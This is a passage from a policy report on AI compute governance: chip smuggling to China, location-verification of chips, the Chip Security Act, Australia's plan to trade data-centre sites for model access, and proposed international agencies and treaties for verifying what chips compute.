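If a trusted server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply over fibre within 20 milliseconds, the chip is at most 2,000 km away. It can't be in China, because the nearest part of China is about 2,400 km away. Bangkok is a little over 800 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 8 milliseconds to rule out China. Network congestion can make a chip that hasn't been moved look too far away, but a chip in China can't reply within the limit.

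Location checks work only if the reply comes from the chip being checked. Each chip therefore needs a secret key that outsiders can't copy, or a smuggler could leave another device in Abu Dhabi to reply in its place. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. The supplier then knows only that the chip has stopped responding, which could equally be due to a fault or a power cut, and still has to send somebody to look. Location checks are most useful for deciding which data centres to inspect.

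On 30 November 2026 Nvidia required "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free. The requirement probably applies to Core42 but not to the large American companies in the UAE. The system covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, equivalent to a fifth of one year's reported supply to the UAE.

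*Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia also created a senior compliance post that reports to both Huang and the board. Reporting to the board matters because sales and compliance can conflict. A government office that received the location data directly would be a more independent check.

### Evidence of smuggling

By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares this to one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure is uncertain because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, but criminal cases confirm that the trade is large. In December 2025, the Justice Department disclosed a network that had exported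 or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or just over 1% of the estimate.

Nvidia long maintained that it had no evidence of chip diversion, but its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) identifies this as his first acknowledgement that advanced chips had been smuggled to China. He also testified that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. Senator Warren accused him of misleading the public and investors.

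Huang's defence shows the limit of relying on what a seller believes. Nvidia sells through computer manufacturers and cloud companies, and may not know where a machine ends up. A rule that applies only when the seller knows of a problem gives the seller a reason not to look for one.

*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) contains little about the Gulf. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, names Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places from which Chinese developers reportedly use American chips remotely. The Gulf's absence from his list might mean that its few large, well-known buyers are easier to watch than hundreds of small resellers, or that American officials have looked less closely at allies.

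### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's main provision, which would require the commerce secretary to mandate a security mechanism, within a year of enactment, for covered chips exported to any foreign country. The requirement would therefore apply to the UAE's approved buyers as well as to companies that need licences.

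The secretary could choose the mechanism, and periodic inspections would be enough. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, makes the good practical objection that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors visit at short notice. The secretary could fix this by ordering random visits.

The wording also ties the initial requirement to techniques "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". The requirement might not cover a better method invented six months later, unless other provisions or a new law added it.

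The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Foster had nothing in writing, but Nvidia imposed its own tracking requirement less than three weeks later, so the claim that tracking is infeasible no longer looks credible, at least where the operator cooperates.

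A better argument against tracking is that customers may fear a chip able to report its location could also let a foreign government watch or disable it. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about this in 2025, and Nvidia insisted that its chips contain no "kill switches". Gulf buyers that want control over their own AI systems may have the same worry.

Congress is close to passing some form of chip-tracking requirement. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new duties for businesses to track their chips, which appear to come from the Chip Security Act. The bill would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, told the reporters that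 it would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The House could vote within days, but as of 8 December the bill had not become law.

### Customers who use chips remotely

A Chinese customer can use a chip that stays at its approved site by renting it over the internet, sending in data and receiving a trained model or a model's answers. Location software would not detect this.

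To catch this, the cloud provider has to know who its customers are. It can ask for company registrations, find out who ultimately owns a business, and check names against official lists of restricted companies. It can also watch for warning signs, such as a new company with no history renting thousands of chips. But a Chinese developer can work through a foreign reseller or a shell company, whose documents may be genuine. The provider can see how heavily a customer uses the chips, and often where it connects from, but not necessarily whom it is working for.

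The UAE rule requires every end user of a licence-free shipment to be on the approved list. But the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service, so someone who only rents time on the chips would probably not count as receiving them.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced remote access rules for chip servers, which took effect on 19 November according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026). Martin reports that the rules concern Malaysia and Singapore and that Nvidia plans to implement them worldwide. That could bring similar checks to the Gulf, though as Nvidia's policy rather than a government requirement. The defence bill would go further by making the department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

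### Who has the chips and what they train

The published terms of the Gulf agreements cover who may hold the chips, where they are and, to some extent, who may use them, but do not require anyone to oversee what a buyer trains. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* describes Stargate UAE, the part of the Abu Dhabi campus planned with OpenAI, as having "enough chips to do basically anything". Leicht expects G42 to serve customers across the region and eventually train its own models.

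G42's first approval would already have been enough for a frontier-sized training run. A GB300 can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. At 40% of that peak, 35,000 of them perform 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. For the model in the earlier example, which needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the calculation is:

1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) = 3.4 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 40 days

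If G42 planned to sell that model in Europe, it would have to notify the European Commission. The published American terms would not require it to notify the US government, which approved the chips. The unpublished reporting requirements might cover training, but the Commerce Department has not indicated that they do.

American officials have come closer to this kind of oversight before. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report some large training runs, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump took office. In May 2025 the department warned that a company may need a licence if its chips will train a model for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but the warning applies only if the company already knows that purpose.

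A modest next step would be to require large buyers to report the planned compute, location and purpose of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The supplier could compare the report with the number of chips it had delivered, but confirming what those chips computed, as some proposals for an international agency would require, is much harder. The requirement would also face a political obstacle because the United States revoked its own reporting duty in January 2025, so it would be asking G42 for a notice that federal law does not require from OpenAI.

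## Australia's plan to trade data centre sites for access to models

The Gulf states accept American conditions to get chips. Australia could instead offer American companies land, electricity and planning approval for data centres in return for guaranteed use of their best models. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), written for the United States Studies Centre, a think tank in Sydney, sets out this proposal in detail. Australian policy so far matches only parts of it.

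Merchant wants guarantees that Australians will get the most capable models on the same terms as Americans, and that US companies will keep enough computing power in Australia to run those models for sensitive work. Running a trained model, known as inference, uses chips every time someone sends a prompt, so a country can need a lot of compute even if it never trains a model.

### How Australia could lose access

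Australia can't realistically develop its own frontier models. Merchant cites an estimate that developing them would cost around US$500 billion, while the most detailed Australian proposal for government-owned "AI factories" is for funding of at most A$5 billion over five years.

The data centres already in Australia give the government less control than their location suggests. The government's GovAI platform runs on the clouds of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft. AWS will also operate a A$2 billion platform for Top Secret material, due to open in 2027. The government has no alternative at that classification. In a A$7 billion partnership with OpenAI, the Australian company NEXTDC owns the building, but the models run on Microsoft's systems. American law applies to the American companies wherever their servers are.

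Developers have also begun to release their strongest models in tiers. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to the US government and a handful of mostly American firms, and gave Australian organisations access later. OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted users. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made nationality a formal criterion by barring foreigners from two Anthropic models. No court settled whether Washington has the legal standing to rank countries' access, so Merchant goes too far in treating the ban as proof that it does. Still, a company facing criminal charges is unlikely to wait for a ruling before complying.

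In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects tiered access to become normal. A new model would go first to US security agencies, then to trusted American firms and perhaps a few foreign ones, and then to customers who pass strict identity checks. Everyone else would get it months later, mostly through limited products such as chatbots. In June the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies that does not include Australia, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

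A shortage of chips could have the same effect without any order from Washington. Each additional user of a frontier model takes up chips that could serve someone else, whereas another copy of ordinary software costs its seller almost nothing. Leicht therefore doubts that being an eager customer will be enough to secure access. Australia is a small market, and a developer that runs short of chips may serve its largest markets first.

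### Three layers of agreement

The top layer of Merchant's plan is a technology prosperity deal between Australia and the United States. The United States has signed such deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea, and agreed in October 2025 to develop one with Australia. Merchant wants Australia's deal to make frontier access a priority, be kept separate from trade disputes, and exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models. The precedent is AUKUS, a defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Under it, the United States certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own, which made licence-free defence trade possible.

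Below that, Australia would negotiate memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Government agencies would get full-strength models, quick access to new versions, and copies that run on classified systems. Private customers would get the same models as American customers, with a price ceiling.

The bottom layer concerns the companies that build data centres. Australia would make planning approval and grid connections depend on their promises about capacity, continuity and price for sensitive government and commercial work.

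Capacity is harder to write into a contract than it sounds. At the ratio used earlier for the Abu Dhabi campus, a 100-megawatt data centre could run about 60,000 H100 chips. Suppose the operator reserves 5% of them, or 3,000, for the Australian government. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, so a model with 10¹² active parameters needs 2 × 10¹² of them. If each chip achieves 20% of its peak speed, the calculation is:

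3,000 × (2 × 10¹⁴) ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 300,000 tokens per second

That would run 6,000 AI agents at 50 tokens a second each. If the next model has five times as many active parameters, the same chips can support only 1,200 agents. A promise of chips therefore loses value as models grow, while a promise of tokens might leave the government with plenty of output from an old model. A better clause would commit the company to a volume of work on whichever model its American customers are using at the time.

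### What governments and companies have signed

Britain's deal with the United States is a weak precedent for Australia's plan. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, signed on 18 September 2025, says the two countries will promote exports of chips, data centres and models and help researchers get computing power. It does not promise Britain access to any frontier model, creates no legal obligations and commits no money.

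Three months later, Washington suspended the deal. British officials said this followed American demands for concessions in unrelated areas of trade, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Britain would have to make "substantial progress" in trade talks before the deal could resume. The memorandum becomes operative only "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement, so the United States could suspend it without giving notice. A country that wants to leave normally gives notice, and its exit takes effect after 180 days unless both sides choose another date.

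Talks restarted in February 2026, but by late October the revival was only partial. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the two sides had still not agreed on Britain's online safety rules or its 2% tax on the British revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. American technology companies had announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, but some of those pledges had since collapsed.

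Australia could easily end up in a similar dispute. Its government is consulting on mandatory standards that would cover frontier model safety as well as power and water, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). The New Daily's *Albanese meets Trump after President rejects AI call* (2026) reports that in September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called for greater human control of AI while President Trump urged faster development. Merchant is right to want a deal that stands alone, but saying so in another non-binding memorandum would not stop a president who wanted to link the two.

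Agreements with laboratories are no firmer. The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic on 1 April mostly covers safety research, economic data, and energy and infrastructure planning. The closest it comes to access is a statement that Anthropic "intends to take steps towards" benefiting local industry and researchers through its infrastructure. It does not mention matching American capabilities, release dates or prices. Access may not have been the main aim, since the ministers' briefing for that day, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (Australian Government, 2026), lists encouraging Anthropic to invest first among its goals. Anthropic (2026) also announced A$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions.

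Microsoft followed on 23 April with a memorandum in which it "commits to meeting" the government's expectations for data centres and says it intends to keep expanding its Australian capacity (Australian Government, 2026). The memorandum does not reserve any of that capacity for sensitive work.

Merchant considers Britain's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stronger because each commits the laboratory to deploying AI within government, but two of them are worded more loosely than that. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties agree to "identify opportunities" for deployment, and most of the specific projects are things the partnership "may include". In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees only to explore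 offering its Gemini models to departments. The DeepMind memorandum does, however, promise British scientists priority access to the company's scientific tools and the AI Security Institute priority access to frontier models.

| Agreement | What it offers on access | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and OpenAI, July 2025 | A search for uses in government and business | None |
| Britain and the United States, September 2025 | Promotion of AI exports; help for researchers who need compute | None; tied to trade progress |
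| Britain and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Priority for scientists and the AI Security Institute | None; runs for 36 months |
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Steps towards local benefits from Anthropic's infrastructure | None |
| Australia and Microsoft, April 2026 | Continued growth of in-country capacity | None |

A government cannot enforce any of these clauses. The firmest language in the DeepMind memorandum concerns personal data, where privacy law already binds both sides. The promises may still be worth having, because a company that publicly breaks one will have more trouble persuading the next government. But they are weakest in the situation that worries Merchant, when a company runs short of chips or its own government tells it to stop.

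Australia has the best chance of making the bottom layer binding, because it can pass the law itself. It hasn't done so yet. Its March 2026 framework, the Expectations, creates no new legal obligations, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But w.media's *Australian government sets national expectations for data centres* reports that the framework asks large operators to offer computing power to Australian startups and researchers on favourable terms, and that proposals that fall short may face slower approval.

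In July, Albanese announced that mandatory standards would follow. Gilbert + Tobin expected them to cover electricity, grid connections, energy efficiency and water (*Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres*, 2026). The prime minister's department (PM&C) then asked for views on AI training and large data centres in its consultation paper *Getting it right* (2026). Merchant would have these standards also include terms on access to models. Data centres currently need approval from several jurisdictions, so the federal government can't make the whole bargain alone.

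### How much bargaining power data centres provide

Any of these terms would depend on Australia having something the United States wants. Merchant sets three tests for such an asset. It must be critical, so that the AI supply chain would stall without it; hard to substitute, so that engineers can't design around it; and scarce, with few other places able to supply it now or later.

Data centres are critical and hard to replace with better algorithms, because developers have used more computing power even as their algorithms have improved. The compute used for frontier training doubles about every six months, according to Merchant, and a grid connection for a new data centre in Virginia takes four to seven years. American companies therefore have good reason to build abroad.

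The big American cloud companies have little reason to build in Australia in particular. Merchant's figures for their disclosed commitments are about US$36.2 billion in India, US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$16.5 billion in Australia. Australia's share of the three is 23%, and Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand also host large sites. If the Australian government demanded too much, a company could serve much of the region from another country. It would still need local servers for Australia's classified work, but that is a small market.

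Merchant accepts that ordinary data centres fail the scarcity test and suggests that Australia host the training of American frontier models instead. Dangerous capabilities can emerge during training, so Washington would want a host it trusts with secrets. Australia already hosts Pine Gap, a joint intelligence base, and belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Britain has expensive electricity and little spare land, and New Zealand has limited generating capacity, which leaves Canada as the only close competitor. Merchant thinks the first country to become a training hub will keep its position for decades.

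The weak point is the assumption that Washington will be so selective. It has already approved enough chips for one Emirati company to train a frontier-sized model, although the United Arab Emirates is not in the Five Eyes. The claim about decades also looks too strong. Power lines and buildings last that long, but the chips, which are the expensive part, need replacing every few years, and each replacement gives the company a chance to move. Vikas Kumar, in the Lowy Institute's *Australia’s AI edge is staying ready, not leading the race*, also wants Australia to become indispensable in selected areas, but warns that nobody knows whether the next bottleneck will be compute, electricity, skills or something else.

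Copyright is a more immediate obstacle. Merchant wants special arrangements to give AI training in Australia more legal certainty. Gilbert + Tobin reports that the issue is unresolved and that the government wants creators to keep control over the use of their work.

Some minerals do better on Merchant's tests. By 2030, Australian-owned or Australian-sourced production is projected to be about 68% of the processed neodymium and praseodymium available from outside China. These metals go into magnets in data centre equipment. Australia's projected share of gallium, which chipmakers use, is 32%, or 55% with a second refinery. The projections assume that every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity, which mining projects often fail to do. Even so, minerals rather than data centres probably led Washington to negotiate, since the October 2025 promise of a technology deal came with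 a minerals agreement.

Australia has continued to offer help with supply chains. On 15 November 2026 it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) reports that the signatories plan working groups on subjects including the adoption of advanced AI, but it mentions no guarantee of access to models. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) describes Australia as helping the United States take control of these supply chains from China. If that help is the most valuable thing Australia can offer, it would be better to settle what Australia gets in return before the working groups start.

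The plan's third asset is testing. Merchant proposes that Australia's AI Safety Institute concentrate on national security and organise joint evaluations among the Five Eyes. A narrow mission is sensible because the institute's budget is A$7.5 million a year, compared with about A$132 million for Britain's institute. Without more money, though, the Australian institute is unlikely to impress American negotiators.

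### Whether hosting would keep the models on

Anthropic's memorandum with Australia was ten weeks old when the June directive led the company to switch off both models there. A binding contract would probably not have prevented this, because Anthropic would still have obeyed the government that could prosecute it, then argued that the order excused it from the contract.

Hosting the models locally could even strengthen the US government's legal position, because the company would have to send the weights to Sydney, which is much easier to call an export than an Australian's use of a model in Virginia. A local data centre would protect Australia from a cut undersea cable or a shortage of capacity elsewhere, but not from a US export order.

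This makes the exemption from export controls the most valuable item on Merchant's list. It would be worth little if it appeared only in a joint statement and not in the American export regulations. The July rule for the United Arab Emirates shows that officials can write exemptions for named foreign buyers. A later administration could repeal an Australian exemption, but it would have to do so openly. The text should also rule out individual letters like the one Anthropic received, because officials could otherwise use them to bypass the exemption in an evening.

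Merchant's broader reply is that the three layers would entangle the two countries. Cutting off a partner it had publicly praised would hurt Washington politically, and American companies would have expensive equipment at stake. Leicht expects those companies to lobby hard against any restriction that threatened their foreign investments.

The argument has some force, because the June shutdown was short and its cost to Anthropic and its customers must have added to the pressure to end it. But the British case counts against it. Britain is at least as close a US ally as Australia, and £31 billion of promised American investment did not prevent the suspension. Most of that money was unspent, so a finished data centre might have been a better deterrent. A host also cannot rely on the cloud companies to take its side. Amazon, which will run Australia's Top Secret cloud, was reportedly the first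 to take the complaint about Fable to the US government.

Cutting off foreigners is also likely to get easier for the US government. Once developers can check their users' nationality in real time, which Anthropic couldn't do in June, the government could exclude foreigners without disrupting American customers, removing one of the main sources of pressure to restore access. Quiet delays are even harder to deter. If Australian agencies received each new model two months after American ones, ministers would have no shutdown to protest against, but the agencies' defences against hackers might always be out of date.

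Leicht suggests a tougher bargain, in which the host would supply cheap energy, or any energy at all, only while the company provided frontier models. A company that broke its promise would be left with a data centre it couldn't run. Merchant argues that a close ally shouldn't make such threats, because the United States values Australia's assets only as long as it trusts Australia. This is their main disagreement, and it matters most for training sites, where Washington would want assurance that the host won't use its leverage over the site.

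An electricity discount that ended automatically if access ended for any reason might satisfy both. Nobody would have to make a threat during a crisis, and the company would know the cost of a cut-off in advance. It would lose the discount even if its own government caused the cut-off, so it would have a reason to object in Washington. But the discount would have to be large enough to matter, and Australian taxpayers or electricity customers would pay for it.

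### Several suppliers, a shared model or open weights

Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, also wants mid-sized countries to import frontier AI but puts more weight on having several sources. The strategy separates three risks:

- **Higher prices or weaker versions.** Agencies and firms should use software that lets them swap one company's model for another's, and avoid data centres that tie them to a single developer.
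- **A squeeze on supply.** A country can't stockpile AI answers as it can oil, so it should buy from data centres in several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and its own territory.
- **A complete cut-off.** The government should keep secure computers of its own for national security work, and have a less capable model available as a fallback.

This is a useful correction to Merchant's plan. Merchant worries about Australia's reliance on AWS but says less about what to do if negotiations fail. Both approaches still leave a country exposed to the US government, because an American model running in Norway is subject to American orders, and so is a second American developer. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects a country much better against companies than against Washington. Leicht admits that no country can remove the risk of a cut-off entirely without building an economy too expensive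 to run in normal times.

Researchers at Oxford University's Oxford Martin School have proposed that mid-sized economies develop advanced AI together. Members would own the model and hold its weights, so no outside government could switch it off, and they could share costs that none can afford alone. But if ten countries split the US$500 billion estimate equally, each would pay US$50 billion, about 14 times the A$5 billion in the Australian proposal. They would also need American-designed chips, and would have to agree on where to put them and whose work would get priority.

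France and Canada have each backed a national developer, Mistral and Cohere respectively, but Merchant says both companies are falling further behind. A joint project would have more money than either, but it would also have to catch up with a frontier that keeps advancing. Leicht fears that if the project failed, it would do so slowly, and ministers would put off import deals because they expected their own model to be ready soon. A smaller project to jointly sustain a developer such as Mistral as a fallback looks more practical for European allies. It would not match the frontier, but it would cost far less and could start with an existing company.

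Open-weight models are the cheapest protection against a cut-off. A copy already on an Australian server would have kept working throughout the June shutdown because no foreign company could have withdrawn it. Merchant and Leicht both object that these models trail the best closed ones and that developers may stop publishing them. Many of the strongest are Chinese, and Merchant rules out China as a source for the national security and economic uses that matter most. Running a model on local servers keeps users' data away from the developer, but someone may still have hidden harmful behaviour in the weights.

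Merchant argues that a lagging model has no strategic use, since it is too weak to replace frontier models when access to them is restricted and unnecessary when it isn't. That argument is fair for a security team defending against attackers with better models. It is much less convincing for a tax office or a hospital, where a model some months old would handle most tasks and an outage would be worse than a small loss of quality. Those services could keep buying American models and hold an open one in reserve, provided they test switching to it before they need to.

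## An international agency backed by control of chips

The Gulf states and Australia rely on decisions that Washington can reverse on its own. An international agency would check all its members against common rules, and control over the supply of chips would give governments a reason to let the agency's inspectors in.

Two detailed designs for such a system have opposite aims. Belfield wants companies to keep building frontier models under common safeguards, while Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want governments to halt that work, possibly for decades. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task). According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026),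 catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

### Chips in exchange for oversight

Belfield's design starts with each state's own rules on notice and approval for large training runs. Data centres would also send auditors anonymised reports on how customers use the chips. An auditor could send a coded query to a random chip. A late response might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would not learn what the chip was computing.

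An International AI Agency would then check that national systems met the same standard. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and gives it the same jobs of setting safeguards, checking compliance and spreading the benefits of the technology. It could grow out of the existing network of government testing institutes. Its staff would first compare companies' conduct with their published policies, and later check data centres remotely. Last, they would visit only the largest sites, where they might open a few racks at random to look for tampering.

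A Secure Chips Agreement would pressure states to take part. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) similarly makes exports of nuclear material depend on IAEA safeguards.

| | Gives | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| State that makes chips or chipmaking equipment | Its own frontier AI rules, records of where chips go, and a refusal to supply states that fail the checks | Assurance that its customers will not undercut its rules or train dangerous models |
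| State that imports chips | The same kind of rules and records, and access for the agency's monitors | Advanced chips in large quantities, and help with skills and computing infrastructure |
| State that stays out | Nothing | No large supply of advanced chips until it complies |

Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to run the export controls. The controlled chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips, so phones and ordinary computers would be unaffected. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of sales.

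The threat to withhold chips works on importers but hardly at all on the United States. If the United States ignored the agency, other members could in theory withhold Taiwanese chips or Dutch chipmaking machines, but Taiwan and several other members depend on American military protection. The United States, which has the leading AI companies, would therefore be bound mainly by its own laws.

Whether China would join is also uncertain. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the export controls, and Western fears of spying. China could later gain access to chips by accepting the checks, an option it doesn't have under the export controls. But until China joined, the agency couldn't tell its members what Chinese developers were doing, and fear of losing to China is a common reason for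 not slowing down AI development.

### A ban on large training runs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives China a central role. It would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level. Companies could keep running those models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

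Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, but smaller ones would not. The developer would show officials its code, data and compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing before training started, and would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Officials could ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if it developed worrying abilities. The treaty would also ban research into better general-purpose training methods and faster AI chips, since either could make the compute limits useless.

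An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the system. It could act only when both countries agreed, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body that did the daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and house it in a declared facility. The state would register each cluster's location, its connections, and the type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Taiwan, which makes most of these chips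 but is not an NPT member, could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the training thresholds. In a fast, low-precision number format, an H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A cluster at the limit would therefore reach the banned level in:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

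It would reach the lower threshold in about a week, so small clusters could break the permission rule but would struggle to break the ban. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with 10,000 chips, but expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To detect those smaller sites, the treaty would rely on sales records, police work and whistleblowers, to whom other members would offer asylum.

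A member that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection. The suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. Each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the Council must approve every inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft bases this procedure, makes inspections harder to block. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop it, and the suspected state has no vote. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries run their own intelligence checks, and a veto would look suspicious.

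Penalties would start with sanctions and could escalate to what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters. A strike on a data centre in the United States or China would risk nuclear war, so the military threat is believable mainly against weaker countries.

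### What nuclear inspectors can see and compel

States under IAEA safeguards declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts against what they find. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors more than 700 facilities and collects data from over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. More than 23,000 seals show whether anyone has moved material or opened equipment. Inspectors also take environmental samples and study satellite images. In states that have accepted a stronger agreement introduced in 1997, they can visit other places to look for undeclared material.

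The IAEA cannot force a country to admit its inspectors. In 1993 North Korea refused its demand to inspect two sites, and the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Other governments had 13 years' warning before the test but failed to stop the programme. An AI agency could fail in the same way even if its technical work were excellent.

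Belfield rejects the view that the IAEA has failed, pointing to its respected safeguards and 178 member states. The agency took years to become effective. It was founded in 1957, its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement for broader inspections came in the early 1970s.

The nuclear system also exempts the strongest states from much of its scrutiny. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises don't have to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA, whereas an AI treaty of the kind Scher and colleagues want would mainly inspect the United States and China. Soviet–American arms control is a closer precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, large vehicles on their way out. They did not need to enter the buildings,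 because a missile has to leave by the gate. Inspections at the gate would not catch a trained model sent out over a network.

Chips are easier to control than uranium in some respects. They have serial numbers, few companies can make them, and a stockpile of them quickly loses its value, while plutonium stays usable for thousands of years. Belfield compares training AI models to enriching uranium, because both need a scarce input and a large plant that uses a lot of power.

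The comparison with nuclear inspection works well for finding a large facility but much less well for establishing what happened inside. Nuclear material gives off radiation that border detectors can pick up, and enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth months later. A chip used last month for a forbidden training run looks exactly like one used to answer customers' questions, and it can switch between the two tasks within minutes. Unlike stolen plutonium, a stolen model can also be copied.

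### Checking what chips compute

Inspectors would therefore have to monitor chips while they run, or reconstruct afterwards what they computed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of controlling or checking chips as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development (R&D), or speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so they would not reflect secret progress. Four of the methods matter most here.

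| Method | What goes in | What it shows | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip metering | A count of operations kept by each chip | How much computing the chip has done | Requires R&D |
| Limits on connections | A cap on the speed of data between groups of chips | Nothing directly, but it slows large training runs | Speculative inside chips; near-term for outside limits on cluster size |
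| Recomputed samples | Snapshots of a model during training, with the code and data | Whether the declared training took place | Requires R&D |
| On-site inspection | Access to buildings, equipment, records and staff | Whether the chips match the register and show signs of tampering | Currently deployable |

**On-chip metering.** H100 chips already count their operations to help engineers find faults. But the chip's own control software can access those counters, so a regulator could not trust figures from an unwilling owner. A more secure design adds a guard processor in a tamper-proof case, which monitors everything that enters and leaves the main chip. Another design spreads 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari doubts that circuits so small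 could also include good defences against physical attack.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose chips that enforce a compute ceiling themselves as well as count compute use. Either kind of hardware would take between 18 months and four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough. A meter on one chip also can't measure the size of a training run, so inspectors would have to know which chips worked together before they could add up the totals.

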